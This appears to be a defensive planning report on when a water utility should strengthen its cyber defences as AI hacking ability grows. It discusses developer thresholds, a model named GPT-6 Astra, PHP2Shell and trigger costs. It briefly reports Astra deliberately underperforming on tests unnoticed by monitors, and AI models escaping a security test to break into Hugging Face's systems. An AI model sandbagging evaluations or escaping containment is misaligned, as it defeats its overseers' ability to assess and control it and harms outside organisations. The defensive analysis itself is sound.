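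A model might also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. It did so when testers pushed it to, which is very different from doing so on its own. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

**Open-weight releases** help show what attackers can use. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best of them, GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier, close to the long end of AISI's measurement. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, a British and American study in July gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent on cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models. This 44-point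 gap is harder to use in the trigger formula, which needs a figure in months, because it doesn't show how long the model needs to catch up.

Developers can also change a model's abilities before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next open-weight Kimi model. This helps defenders, but it makes the signpost less reliable, because anyone who has the parameters can train the model further. The utility should treat the score at release as a minimum estimate of the model's hacking ability.

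**The time from disclosure to exploitation** fell sharply before AI could do much hacking. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. A planner using this number to detect a jump in AI capability would have raised the alarm years too soon. The number is still the right signpost for patching, because the utility's patching fails when attackers are faster than its engineers, whatever the cause.

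**Observed attacks** are the most convincing evidence for a sceptical director. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three events in under a year. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. In July 2026 an AI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in one Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments, and three events are too few to establish a trend, but they show that well-resourced attackers may have almost no lag.

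Booz Allen also argues that a model's score understates the risk, because attackers combine models with tools and with software that lets the models work unattended. The PaperCut attacker did this with a cheap open-weight model, and a signpost limited to the strongest models would have missed it.

**Insurers** base their prices on past claims and competition for customers. American cyber premiums rose steeply in 2021, after two years of heavy ransomware losses, and fell from 2023 even though the attacks continued. Policy wording may be a better sign than price. In 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members to exclude losses from some state-backed cyber attacks from March 2023. If the utility's insurer proposed a similar exclusion for AI-run attacks, the board would learn that a company with money at stake no longer trusted its own estimates of the risk.

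### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Some AI developers publish capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. These thresholds are worth examining because one of them provided a public warning in August 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers whose policies include them. The Chinese makers of GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, whose models attackers can download, are not among the twelve.

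OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model that has tools is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
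- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

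OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to test its safeguards harder.

OpenAI was already dealing with an incident from July, when other models it had built broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for a two-week pause in one stage of training for models the company planned to release. The company also paused its largest training run of that kind, restarted it on 28 August, and continued smaller work throughout.

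OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first model it had placed at that level. Its experts had given Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core. They supervised the model but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break out of the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

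Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so whether Astra could attack "many" hardened systems depends on what counts as hardened. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

The release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more requests. In one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software monitors users and can stop a task. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access next. Businesses got the model first so that they could fix their weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

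### What the case means for an outside defender

A utility could have used this warning only if it was ready to act on it. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run, so its release is a reasonable marker for when basic defences stop being enough. If open-weight models trail it by four to seven months, attackers will be able to download something comparable between early January and early April 2027, two months earlier than if the lag is counted from GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows when the second layer would be ready, depending on which signal the board acted on.

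| Signal | Date | Ready, with two months to decide | Ready, with approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first treats a model as High | February 2026 | October 2026 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | 7 August 2026 | Early April 2027 | Early February 2027 |
| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 1 September 2026 | Early May 2027 | Early March 2027 |
| AISI publishes the Zero Energy results | 1 December 2026 | Early August 2027 | Early June 2027 |

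The August statement came almost four months before the official test results. A utility that had approval in advance and acted on the statement would be ready in the middle of the dangerous period. A utility that waited for AISI would be late even if attackers took the full seven months.

The lower threshold, High, would have been the most useful signal for the utility in February. The Critical level concerns hardened systems, and a water company that patches at planned shutdowns is "reasonably hardened" at most. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. In February no model had yet finished even AISI's weakly defended network, so a board that spent £8m in response to "High" would have made the right decision on thin evidence.

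A developer writes thresholds to decide how to handle its own models. Astra crossing the line did not mean that criminals had the capability, or that the public would never get the model. The meaning of a level can also change. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework left room for OpenAI to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, although OpenAI had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium risk". By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The utility's plan should therefore describe the ability itself in plain words instead of naming a level.

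It also cannot rely on one company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that people should prepare for the same development outside OpenAI. A rival might reach the same ability without announcing it.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but the danger does not follow. A missed alarm occurs when the danger arrives before the trigger fires, or too soon afterwards for the defensive measure to be ready. A lower trigger value produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones, so the best setting depends on how much harm each does.

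For the utility, a false alarm wastes the £8m second layer. A missed alarm costs £0.5m for every month that attackers hold the capability and the layer is not working. Suppose a doubtful signal arrives, and a clearer one will follow in m months. If the danger is real, each month of waiting adds a month to the gap. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, c the monthly cost of the gap and p the probability that the signal is right. Ordering at once has the lower expected cost if:

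p > C / (C + c × m)

With C at £8m, c at £0.5m a month and a four-month wait, roughly the time between the August statement and AISI's results, the board should order at once only if it is more than 80 per cent sure. But the £0.5m leaves out the harm to customers from a long outage. If the board valued the gap at £2m a month, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. The directors only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

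Cheap preparation should start on weaker evidence. The £1m of early design saves three months, worth £1.5m, if the danger is real, so the utility should start the design work when it is more than 40 per cent sure of the danger. The board then has two triggers, an early one for the £1m and a later one, based on better evidence, for the rest of the measure.

The same trade-off can go into the trigger formula as a safety margin. Each month of margin lowers the trigger value by about 14 per cent when the doubling time is 4.7 months. With a lag of four months, a three-month margin moves the trigger from 8.9 hours to 5.7 hours.

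Several signposts can do better than one, depending on how the board combines them. Suppose the utility has three independent signposts, each of which gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of years and catches 70 per cent of real jumps in time. These figures are invented.

| The board acts when | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Real jumps caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signpost fires | 49% | 97% |
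| Any two fire | 10% | 78% |
| All three fire | 1% | 34% |

Real signposts are not independent. OpenAI's designation, Irregular's scores and AISI's range results in late 2026 all concerned the Astra models, and a flaw in the testing of one model could have affected several of these signposts. The utility learns more from a second signpost of a different kind, such as a test on its own network, than from another score for the same model.

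The formula also omits the effect of false alarms on later decisions. A director who had voted for emergency spending after the Five Eyes' June warning, and then seen a quiet summer, might have been slower to vote for it again. This is another reason to attach small, reversible steps to the early signals.

### The utility's list of triggers

Each trigger needs a source the utility can check, an unambiguous value and an action the board has already agreed. The costs below assume the board has not yet paid for the design work.

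| What the utility watches | Trigger | What it starts | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements by leading AI developers | One of them has, or cannot rule out having, a model that can attack a reasonably hardened company without human help | Design of the second layer | £1m |
| Published tests on simulated networks | A model takes over an unwatched company network, with no planted route through it, in at least half its runs | The rest of the second layer | £7m |
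| The utility's own test | Hired testers with the strongest available model get from a staff login to the pump controls | The rest of the second layer | £7m |
| Open-weight releases | An open-weight model achieves either of those two results | Round-the-clock alarm cover, and crews on standby to disconnect the control systems | Overtime |
| Time from patch to exploit, for products the utility uses | Shorter than the utility's own patching time | Taking the affected systems offline until engineers have patched them | Inconvenience |

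The utility's own test cannot saturate the way a public one does, because it measures the defences the board is worried about. Ordinary versions of AI models are poor tools for this test because they refuse most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, responded to 95 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Testers with access to a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber will get a better reading.

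Two of these triggers have already been met. The trigger for design work was met in August at the latest, and AISI's Zero Energy results on 1 December met the trigger for the rest of the second layer. Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones in the spring did not meet that second trigger, because AISI had planted the weaknesses along that route. The board might object that nobody was monitoring the Zero Energy network, but before relying on that objection, it should find out who responds to the utility's own alarms at night.

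## When capability or attackers move faster than the plan

The utility's triggers only help if the board sees a signal while it still has time to act. It may not have that time if AI capability jumps, as it did twice in 2026, or if attackers change their methods, as they do when the old ones stop working.

### A release that skips the trigger

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, the 4.9-hour trigger gives the utility eight months to approve and install the second layer. In that time the horizon rises by 1.7 doublings to 16 hours, the tipping point of the basics. But if the best model is just below the trigger and the next release is 1.7 doublings better, the indicator passes the trigger and the tipping point on the same day, and the utility's only remaining warning time is the attacker lag.

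If a board had assumed a four-month lag and set its trigger at 8.9 hours, an even smaller jump, less than one doubling, would use up its margin.

Steps large enough to skip the trigger have already happened. In the eight months to spring 2026, the measured time horizon doubled almost five times, compared with the 1.7 doublings expected from the trend. The low starting point may exaggerate the excess of about three doublings, but the step would still be large enough unless nearly half of that excess was spurious.

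If the lag is four months and deciding and installing take eight, the second layer starts working four months after attackers get the capability. Triggered's regret is £1m plus £0.5m for each month of that gap, or £3.0m, which is exactly the limit the board set. Advance approval removes the two months of deliberation, cutting the gap to two months and the regret to £2.0m.

A safety margin in the trigger value gives little protection against a sudden jump in capability. Absorbing a jump of J doublings requires a margin of J × D months, where D is the doubling time. For three doublings that is about 14 months, which would lower the trigger from 4.9 hours to 37 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 was little more than one doubling below 37 minutes in September 2025. A margin wide enough for the jumps of 2026 therefore means buying the measure straight away.

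### What cannot wait for a signal

If AI capability jumps straight to the tipping point, the gap equals the time to decide plus the time to install, minus the attacker lag. The trigger value doesn't affect this gap, so changing the trigger can't close it. Any defence that takes longer than the attacker lag to decide on and install will be late unless work on it starts before any signal.

The utility only needs to finish enough of the measure early for the rest to fit inside the lag. With eight months of work and a four-month lag, it needs to do four months of the work in advance. The table shows what two kinds of preparation achieve, with regrets in millions of pounds.

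| Preparation | Months from signal to working layer | Regret after a jump, 4-month lag | Regret after a jump, no lag | Regret in the slow future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the retainer | 8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Approval in advance | 6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Early design | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The rule identifies what will be late, but the board still has to decide whether being on time is worth the money. Approval is free, so it comes first. Approval leaves a gap of two months, so only two of the three months that early design saves would count. Early design saves £1m in the jump and wastes £1m in the slow future, so it is worth paying for if a jump is more likely than no arrival at all. Against an attacker with no lag, all three months would count.

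The full network rebuild takes twelve months, plus two for the decision. Even with a ten-month lag, the longest AISI has measured, the utility would have to complete four months of that work before any signal, and with a four-month lag, ten months of it. During planned shutdowns, the engineers could do the parts that are useful anyway, such as giving the control systems their own accounts.

The result depends heavily on the lag, so the board should plan for four months, the short end of the measured range. State attackers may have no lag, so a measure against them can wait only if staff can carry it out on the day it is needed.

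### Buying time in advance

Advance approval costs no money, but the directors give up the chance to object if the signal turns out to be doubtful, and a false alarm would waste £7m. They can limit the risk by defining the signal precisely, capping the sum and letting the approval expire after a year.

Designs go out of date, so if the utility replaces its firewalls a year after the survey, engineers will have to redo part of the work. Spare equipment also ages, and the utility has to keep its software patched while it is in storage. But spares can replace units that fail in ordinary times, so the money is not entirely lost if no jump comes.

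Spare staff time is harder to keep. If the utility's engineers are fully booked, an approved order will wait for them just as it would have waited for the board. The cheapest solution may be for the utility to agree beforehand with the affected managers which projects it will stop when the trigger is met.

### What a retainer is worth

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later on terms fixed now. In 1977 the economist Stewart Myers pointed out that many business opportunities have the same structure, and called them real options. The utility's retainer is a real option, because the utility pays £1m for the right to have the second layer six months after ordering it. If the capability never reaches attackers, the utility lets the right lapse.

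In the jump future, the capability arrives without warning after six months. Without the retainer, the utility waits twelve months for the second layer and its total cost is £20.6m. With the retainer, the total is £18.6m, including the fee. Before the fee, the retainer is therefore worth £3m in that future and nothing in the slow one.

If these are the only two futures, the most the utility should pay for the retainer depends on the chance of a jump and on what it would do without one.

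| Chance of a jump | Cheapest course without a retainer | Most the retainer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Buy the basics, and queue if a jump comes | £0.3m |
| 33% | The same | £1.0m |
| 57% | Queueing and buying now cost the same | £1.7m |
| 64% | Buy the second layer now | £1.0m |
| 80% | Buy the second layer now | Nothing |

The retainer is worth its £1m fee when the chance of a jump is between about 33 and 64 per cent. Below that range the utility is unlikely to use it, and above it the utility should stop waiting. Options are generally most valuable to people who are least sure what they will need, so the retainer suits a board that cannot agree on a date.

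Waiting also gives the utility time to learn whether the second layer works. If the utility orders on the day of the jump, the layer is ready in month 12 and saves £0.5m a month for two years. That is £12m in savings for £8m, a gain of £4m. Suppose instead that the true saving is equally likely to be £0.25m or £0.75m a month, and that the utility can tell which in the first weeks after the jump. If the saving is £0.25m, it does not order. If the saving is £0.75m, it orders and gains £10m. The average gain therefore rises from £4m to £5m. This supports waiting, but it does not justify paying more for the retainer, because the utility could also decline to order without one.

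Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn, applied similar reasoning to security budgets in 2003, arguing that it can be rational for a company to hold back part of the money until a breach shows where it is needed. That is sensible when the breach is a stolen mailing list, but not when it could shut down a water company's operations.

A retainer helps only if the contractor has enough crews to honour it. Suppose the contractor has sold 20 retainers and has five crews, each of which needs six months per job. If all 20 customers call after a jump, the first five get their second layer in month 6 and the last five in month 24. The second five wait twelve months, as long as they would have waited without a retainer. Before signing, the utility should ask how many other customers have retainers and try to get a named crew or a place in the queue written into the contract.

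Formulas from financial markets don't help to price such a contract, because they require the price history of something people trade, and nobody trades capability jumps. The utility can calculate the break-even probabilities in the table from its own estimates alone.

### Limiting the damage during the gap

The other way to survive a gap is to reduce the harm done each month. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2025) considers what happens if an AI system suddenly finds many new flaws of one kind. Operators of critical systems would be exposed until somebody developed a remedy, and he suggests they may need to switch some systems off in the meantime. He wants them to plan those decisions beforehand.

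An approved emergency action is a decision of this sort, written down with the condition that starts it, its maximum duration and the condition that ends it. The utility's most important one is to disconnect the control systems from the office network and suppliers. This costs £0.2m and would save £0.5m even over a two-month gap, and crews are more likely to keep up manual work for two months than for six.

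Switching systems off can itself cause damage. A link that lets intruders reach an unstaffed pumping station may also carry its flood alarm. Lohn warns that an unreliable configuration change can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, so the utility needs to test both the disconnection and the reconnection.

A cheaper option is to build deliberate delays into the defenders' own systems. Lohn's examples include slowing suspicious connections and requiring a person to confirm before files are deleted. The utility could allow changes to the settings of only one pumping station every ten minutes. With 40 stations, an intruder would need at least six and a half hours to change them all. In the PaperCut campaign, the AI agents that gained full control of a network did so in five to 144 minutes, so the delay would give staff much more time to notice. It would also slow the utility's own engineers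 during a storm, so they would need an override, which attackers would look for.

Faster recovery helps even against attacks that nobody has imagined. If an outage costs a fixed amount a day, cutting recovery from ten days to three cuts the loss by 70 per cent, whatever the cause. Jackson (2026) makes a broader version of this argument for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects AI accidents to recur, and argues that firms and countries that handle them well could overtake those that built the technology first. His argument rests on four invented scenarios, so it gives a reason to consider spending on recovery but no estimate of the return.

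### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 defenders had almost no warning of two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. Then Calif, a security company, used AI to build working attacks that let an outsider run commands on a web server. The models came from OpenAI, according to *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the affair as the result of old technological debt, made worse by delay.

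Calif told the PHP Foundation, the small non-profit that maintains the language, and the two spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to install the fix before the public announcement on 21 October. But word leaked early, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records a scan of its sensors five hours before publication by a program whose name already contained the flaw's catalogue number. CJ Moses reported on the AWS Security Blog that someone had tried to use the flaws against one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the patch, through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. Whittaker thinks that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

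Many organisations chose to take services offline temporarily. Banks and airlines in Japan did so (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The British government took down 32 services, mostly as a precaution during patching (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*).

Attacks came quickly and mostly failed. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and millions by the next morning. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had expected attackers to succeed much sooner. One researcher told reporters that his team had built a working attack in less than a day, but most attackers could not. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts on its sensors in the first week and two successes, both on 28 October from the same address.

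Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. But no mass break-in followed, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The attack was hard to carry out, the largest hosts had patched early, and many exposed sites had closed or patched within hours. Nobody can separate these three effects, so the outcome alone cannot settle the question. Whittaker credits both the coordinated disclosure and luck, and doubts that the luck will last.

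Operators can decide whether to close a site without knowing whether attackers will break in. Suppose taking the utility's customer website offline costs £20,000 a day in extra phone calls, and a break-in would cost £1m. Closing for a day is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points. If a patch exists, the site needs to close only until engineers install it, and a twelve-hour closure is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than one point. On the afternoon of 21 October, with attacks multiplying and the BSI expecting them to succeed quickly, closing was a reasonable choice for operators who could not patch at once.

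The rule about the attacker lag also applies on this shorter scale. The most skilled attackers made their first attempt four days before the patch, so no patching team could have been fast enough. Only defences already in place could help, such as servers with few privileges and staff who watch the alarms. Ordinary attackers needed about a week to break into a GreyNoise decoy, so a site that patched within a day was probably in time against them. ITmedia NEWS's *PHP2Shell、公表4日前に悪用の試み 「公表日より前にさかのぼって調査を」とAmazon* (2026) reported Amazon's advice to set deadlines in hours and to search the logs from before the announcement. The log search is needed because patching a server does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

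Defenders may have less than a week to patch the next flaw. In April 2026, hosting companies that use cPanel, a program for managing web servers, had 27 hours between the maker's notice and public attack code, according to rfxn (2026). In July, WordPress, the most widely used website software, published a fix. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) recorded the first probe the next morning and mass exploitation in under 48 hours.

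A month after the October patches, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a second flaw that reopened the same route. A utility that had relied on rushing out the first patch would have had to respond again, while one that had moved its old PHP pages off the internet could have ignored both announcements.

### Attackers who choose where to strike

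Attackers look for the weakest point in a defence. AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) describes a years-long state-sponsored campaign. The group came to rely less on exploiting software flaws and more on equipment that customers had set up badly at the edge of their networks, so faster patching would not have stopped the campaign. The group still stole login details and moved deeper into its victims' networks, with fewer resources and less risk of exposure.

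The same behaviour can make the second layer not worth its cost to the utility. Suppose the layer guards the crossing between the office and the control systems, and 80 per cent of the extra loss in the jump future comes through that crossing. The rest comes through a connection that a supplier uses for remote repairs. Without the layer, the extra loss over the 30 months remaining when the capability arrives would be £15m. A layer that is ready by then would prevent £12m of that loss and cost £8m. But if attackers switch to the supplier's connection and cause half of the blocked losses that way, the layer saves only £6m and the utility would have done better without it. Suppose the utility could spend another £1m to keep the supplier's connection closed except during repairs. The two measures together would prevent the full £15m loss for £9m, at least until attackers tried another route,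 such as an insider or a forged delivery note.

Game theory studies choices like this, where each side's best move depends on the other's. In the version most useful to defenders, the Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defences before choosing where to strike. Suppose the utility has one analyst on the night shift, who can watch either the office crossing or the supplier's connection. An attack on the watched route fails, while an attack on the unwatched one costs the utility £2m if it comes through the office and £1m if it comes through the supplier. If the analyst always watches the office, attackers use the supplier's connection and each attack costs £1m. If the analyst picks at random and watches the office two nights out of three, each attack costs £0.67m on average by either route. This works even if the attackers know the odds, as long as they cannot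 tell which route the analyst is watching that night. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using a program based on this idea to place checkpoints and dog patrols.

An analyst could not have reached that answer from a table of fixed futures, because in each future the best choice is to watch the route the attackers will use.

These models still need someone to estimate what attackers can do. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which an imaginary opponent changes the conditions, within a set range, after the decision-maker has chosen. They prove that widening the range can never improve the worst result, so a planner who assumes too narrow a range may think a choice safer than it is. They write about scientific experiments and medical treatment, and their opponent is a device for finding worst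 cases, so the paper gives no evidence about hackers. But a utility company that modelled only attacks through its office network would make the same error.

### Moving the attack to somebody else

Hardening one organisation can send attackers to another. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but led terrorists to take hostages in other ways. In cyber defence, suppose a gang has enough people for two break-ins a month and chooses among ten similar utilities. Each utility has a 20 per cent chance of being a victim in any month. If one hardens its network so well that the gang ignores it, the chance for each of the other nine rises to about 22 per cent, and the country still has two break-ins a month.

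AI weakens this effect. The gang in the example has to choose its targets because it is short of people, but the PaperCut attacker's agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. When an attacker can try everyone, a utility gains less from being slightly better protected than its neighbour, and harms the neighbour less by improving. A state that wants to disable one particular water company will not switch to an easier target either.

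Hidden defences can also protect people who don't have them. In 1998, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a concealed radio transmitter that lets police trace a stolen car. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and thefts fell across whole cities, even among owners who had not bought it. Decoy servers are a rough equivalent. According to Moses, Amazon's decoys received requests from criminals' AI agents between early October and early November 2026 that included the agents' working memory from their campaigns. Amazon could then warn other targets.

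### Triggers that attackers can read

London can publish the Thames Barrier's limit of 50 closures a year because publishing it doesn't affect the tides. But an attacker who learned the utility's triggers could use them in at least two ways.

The first is to attack before the trigger is met. If attackers know that the utility will order its second layer once an open-weight model can take over a company network, those who already have that ability through a stolen or private model know how long they have. They would also have a reason to keep their attacks out of incident statistics, for example by not using their best tools on targets that report incidents.

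It may be easier to set off the alarm on purpose. Suppose the utility takes its website offline whenever the number of attack attempts passes some level. The 209,276 attempts GreyNoise saw on the PHP flaws came from just 414 addresses, so producing a large number takes little effort. Anyone could then shut the website with a script, costing the utility £20,000 a day. Worse, an attacker who knew which alarm would make the utility disconnect its control systems could send crews out to the pumping stations on a chosen night. Repeated false alarms would also teach staff to ignore a real one.

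The utility can make such tricks harder by basing disruptive actions on signals that are hard to fake, such as a software maker's notice or a test of its own network. It can use attack counts to trigger minor actions, like calling in an extra analyst. It can also announce that it has a plan but keep the exact thresholds private. Attackers have less to gain if they expect the utility to disconnect quickly and run by hand, and they don't need to know the thresholds to expect that. Keeping thresholds private limits what could go in a public registry of if-then plans, which some AI governance researchers favour. Organisations could file their plans with a regulator in confidence, but other defenders would then lose some of the benefit of seeing them.

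### Whether the methods survive the differences

Critics could argue that these differences ruin the comparison with flood planning. Adaptive pathways depend on a slowly changing quantity that planners can watch, and a sudden jump in capability leaves them without one. RDM and regret tables assume that the board's choice of plan doesn't change the possible futures, but real attackers can adapt after seeing the plan. Even if a plan passed 48 tests, attackers could look for an attack that the tests didn't cover.

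The criticism is strongest against copying the methods unchanged, and it is right that the utility's regret table ignored how attackers would react. But the analyst can model those reactions by adding a spreadsheet column for the share of blocked losses that return by another route, with values of none, half and all. The results would then show which plans do well only if attackers don't adapt. Where attackers have a choice of routes, the analyst can enter the most damaging one for each plan before calculating regret, much as in the model of encryption choices, where the attacker's budget was unknown.

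Flood planners face these problems more than the critics suppose. Sea levels could rise abruptly if an ice sheet broke up, and people respond to flood defences. Geographers have long observed that a new levee encourages building on the land behind it, so a later flood does more damage.

These differences change the balance between preparing and waiting. Jumps in capability shorten the warning, so defenders have to do more of the work before any signal appears. Attackers who switch routes make it less useful to block a single route and more useful to have measures that work whichever route they take, such as offline backups, hand-operated valves and accounts with limited permissions.

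The triggers still help against ordinary criminals, who have trailed the strongest models by four months or more. Against a state with no lag, the triggers come too late to get the second layer in place, so the board has to choose between buying it now and accepting a gap. With approval and early design already done, the gap is three months, and waiting has a smaller maximum regret than buying everything now if each month of the gap costs less than about £2.3m. Without that preparation, the gap is eight months and that threshold falls to about £0.9m a month.

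The £0.5m in the running example is below both limits. But a 1% monthly chance of a £200m blackout costs £2m a month on average. At that level, an unprepared utility should order the second layer immediately, while a prepared one can still narrowly justify waiting.

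## Who watches, who decides and who gets help

The utility now has triggers, approved emergency actions and some work to start without waiting for a signal. A trigger works only if someone notices that a signpost has reached it and someone else then spends the money.

### A trigger on one page

The board can name one person in advance to watch each signpost, because when a whole team is responsible, everyone can assume that a colleague has looked. It can also commit the decision-maker to going ahead with the order unless the directors vote to stop it, and put the money in a reserve. Finally, it can set a date to review the signposts, because they stop being useful over time, as AISI's short exercises did within months.

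Suppose the board had signed the following sheet for the second layer in July 2026. The names are fictional.

| Entry | The utility's answer |
|---|---|
| Measure | Second layer of defence around the control systems |
| Trigger point | In a published test, a model takes over an unwatched company network, with no planted route through it, in at least half its runs. Or hired testers get from a staff login to the pump controls |
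| Watcher | Asha Rao, security analyst (deputy: Tom Field) |
| Routine | Reads the test results of AISI and the leading developers every Monday, and logs the check even if nothing has changed |
| Confirmation | Within two working days, the head of operations checks the result against the wording above, without reopening the wording |
| Decision | The chief executive places the order within five working days. Only a majority of the board can stop it, giving written reasons |
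| Money | Up to £7m from a reserve. The £1m for design has its own sheet and an earlier trigger |
| Staff | Two engineers leave the billing upgrade, as its manager has agreed |
| Stopping point | The board may cancel before installation starts if the testers withdraw their result |
| Review | January and July, and whenever testers retire a test named here |
| Expiry | 31 July 2027, unless the board signs again |
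| Rehearsal | One afternoon each spring, with an invented test result |

The design work would have started in August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. Rao would log them at her next Monday check, on 7 December, and the order would go out by 16 December. Because the design would already be finished, the layer would be working from mid-March 2027. A board that started from nothing on 1 December and took two months to decide would have the layer in early August. If attackers can download a model like GPT-6 Astra between January and April, the sheet saves the utility about £2m to £2.3m.

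A board that has no such sheet should order the second layer now and write a sheet for the next live trigger, the release of an open-weight model with the same ability. The watcher's job is harder for that trigger, because a utility analyst cannot test a new model on a company network over a weekend. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wants the US Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. The watcher would have to piece together evidence of real attacks from several sources. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes the main gap in governance as a lack of evidence on actual misuse, because each group involved sees only part of the picture. Ten utilities could sensibly share one watcher.

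### Why warnings fail to start anything

**Unclear authority.** In March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. The credit agency Equifax forwarded the warning to more than 400 employees and told them to patch within 48 hours. The mailing list was out of date and omitted the people responsible for patching one vulnerable website. Attackers entered through that site in May and took the records of about 148 million people. A congressional inquiry partly blamed unclear lines of authority in the company's IT management.

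The same month, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run its hospitals. In March and April, the health service's central IT body had told trusts to install the relevant patch. According to the National Audit Office, the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had done so. The department had also written a response plan but not rehearsed it locally, so at first nobody was sure who should lead.

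**Yearly budgets.** The US government gave out about 85 million protective masks from its medical stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Congress funds the stockpile year by year, and other purchases took priority. Measures that take a long time to prepare suffer most from yearly budgeting, because a manager can postpone them in any single year without visible harm.

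Drought warnings can fail to bring help in time when no money is committed in advance. Forecasters warned of a food crisis in Somalia from August 2010, but donors gave most of their money after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died, partly because of war and restrictions on aid.

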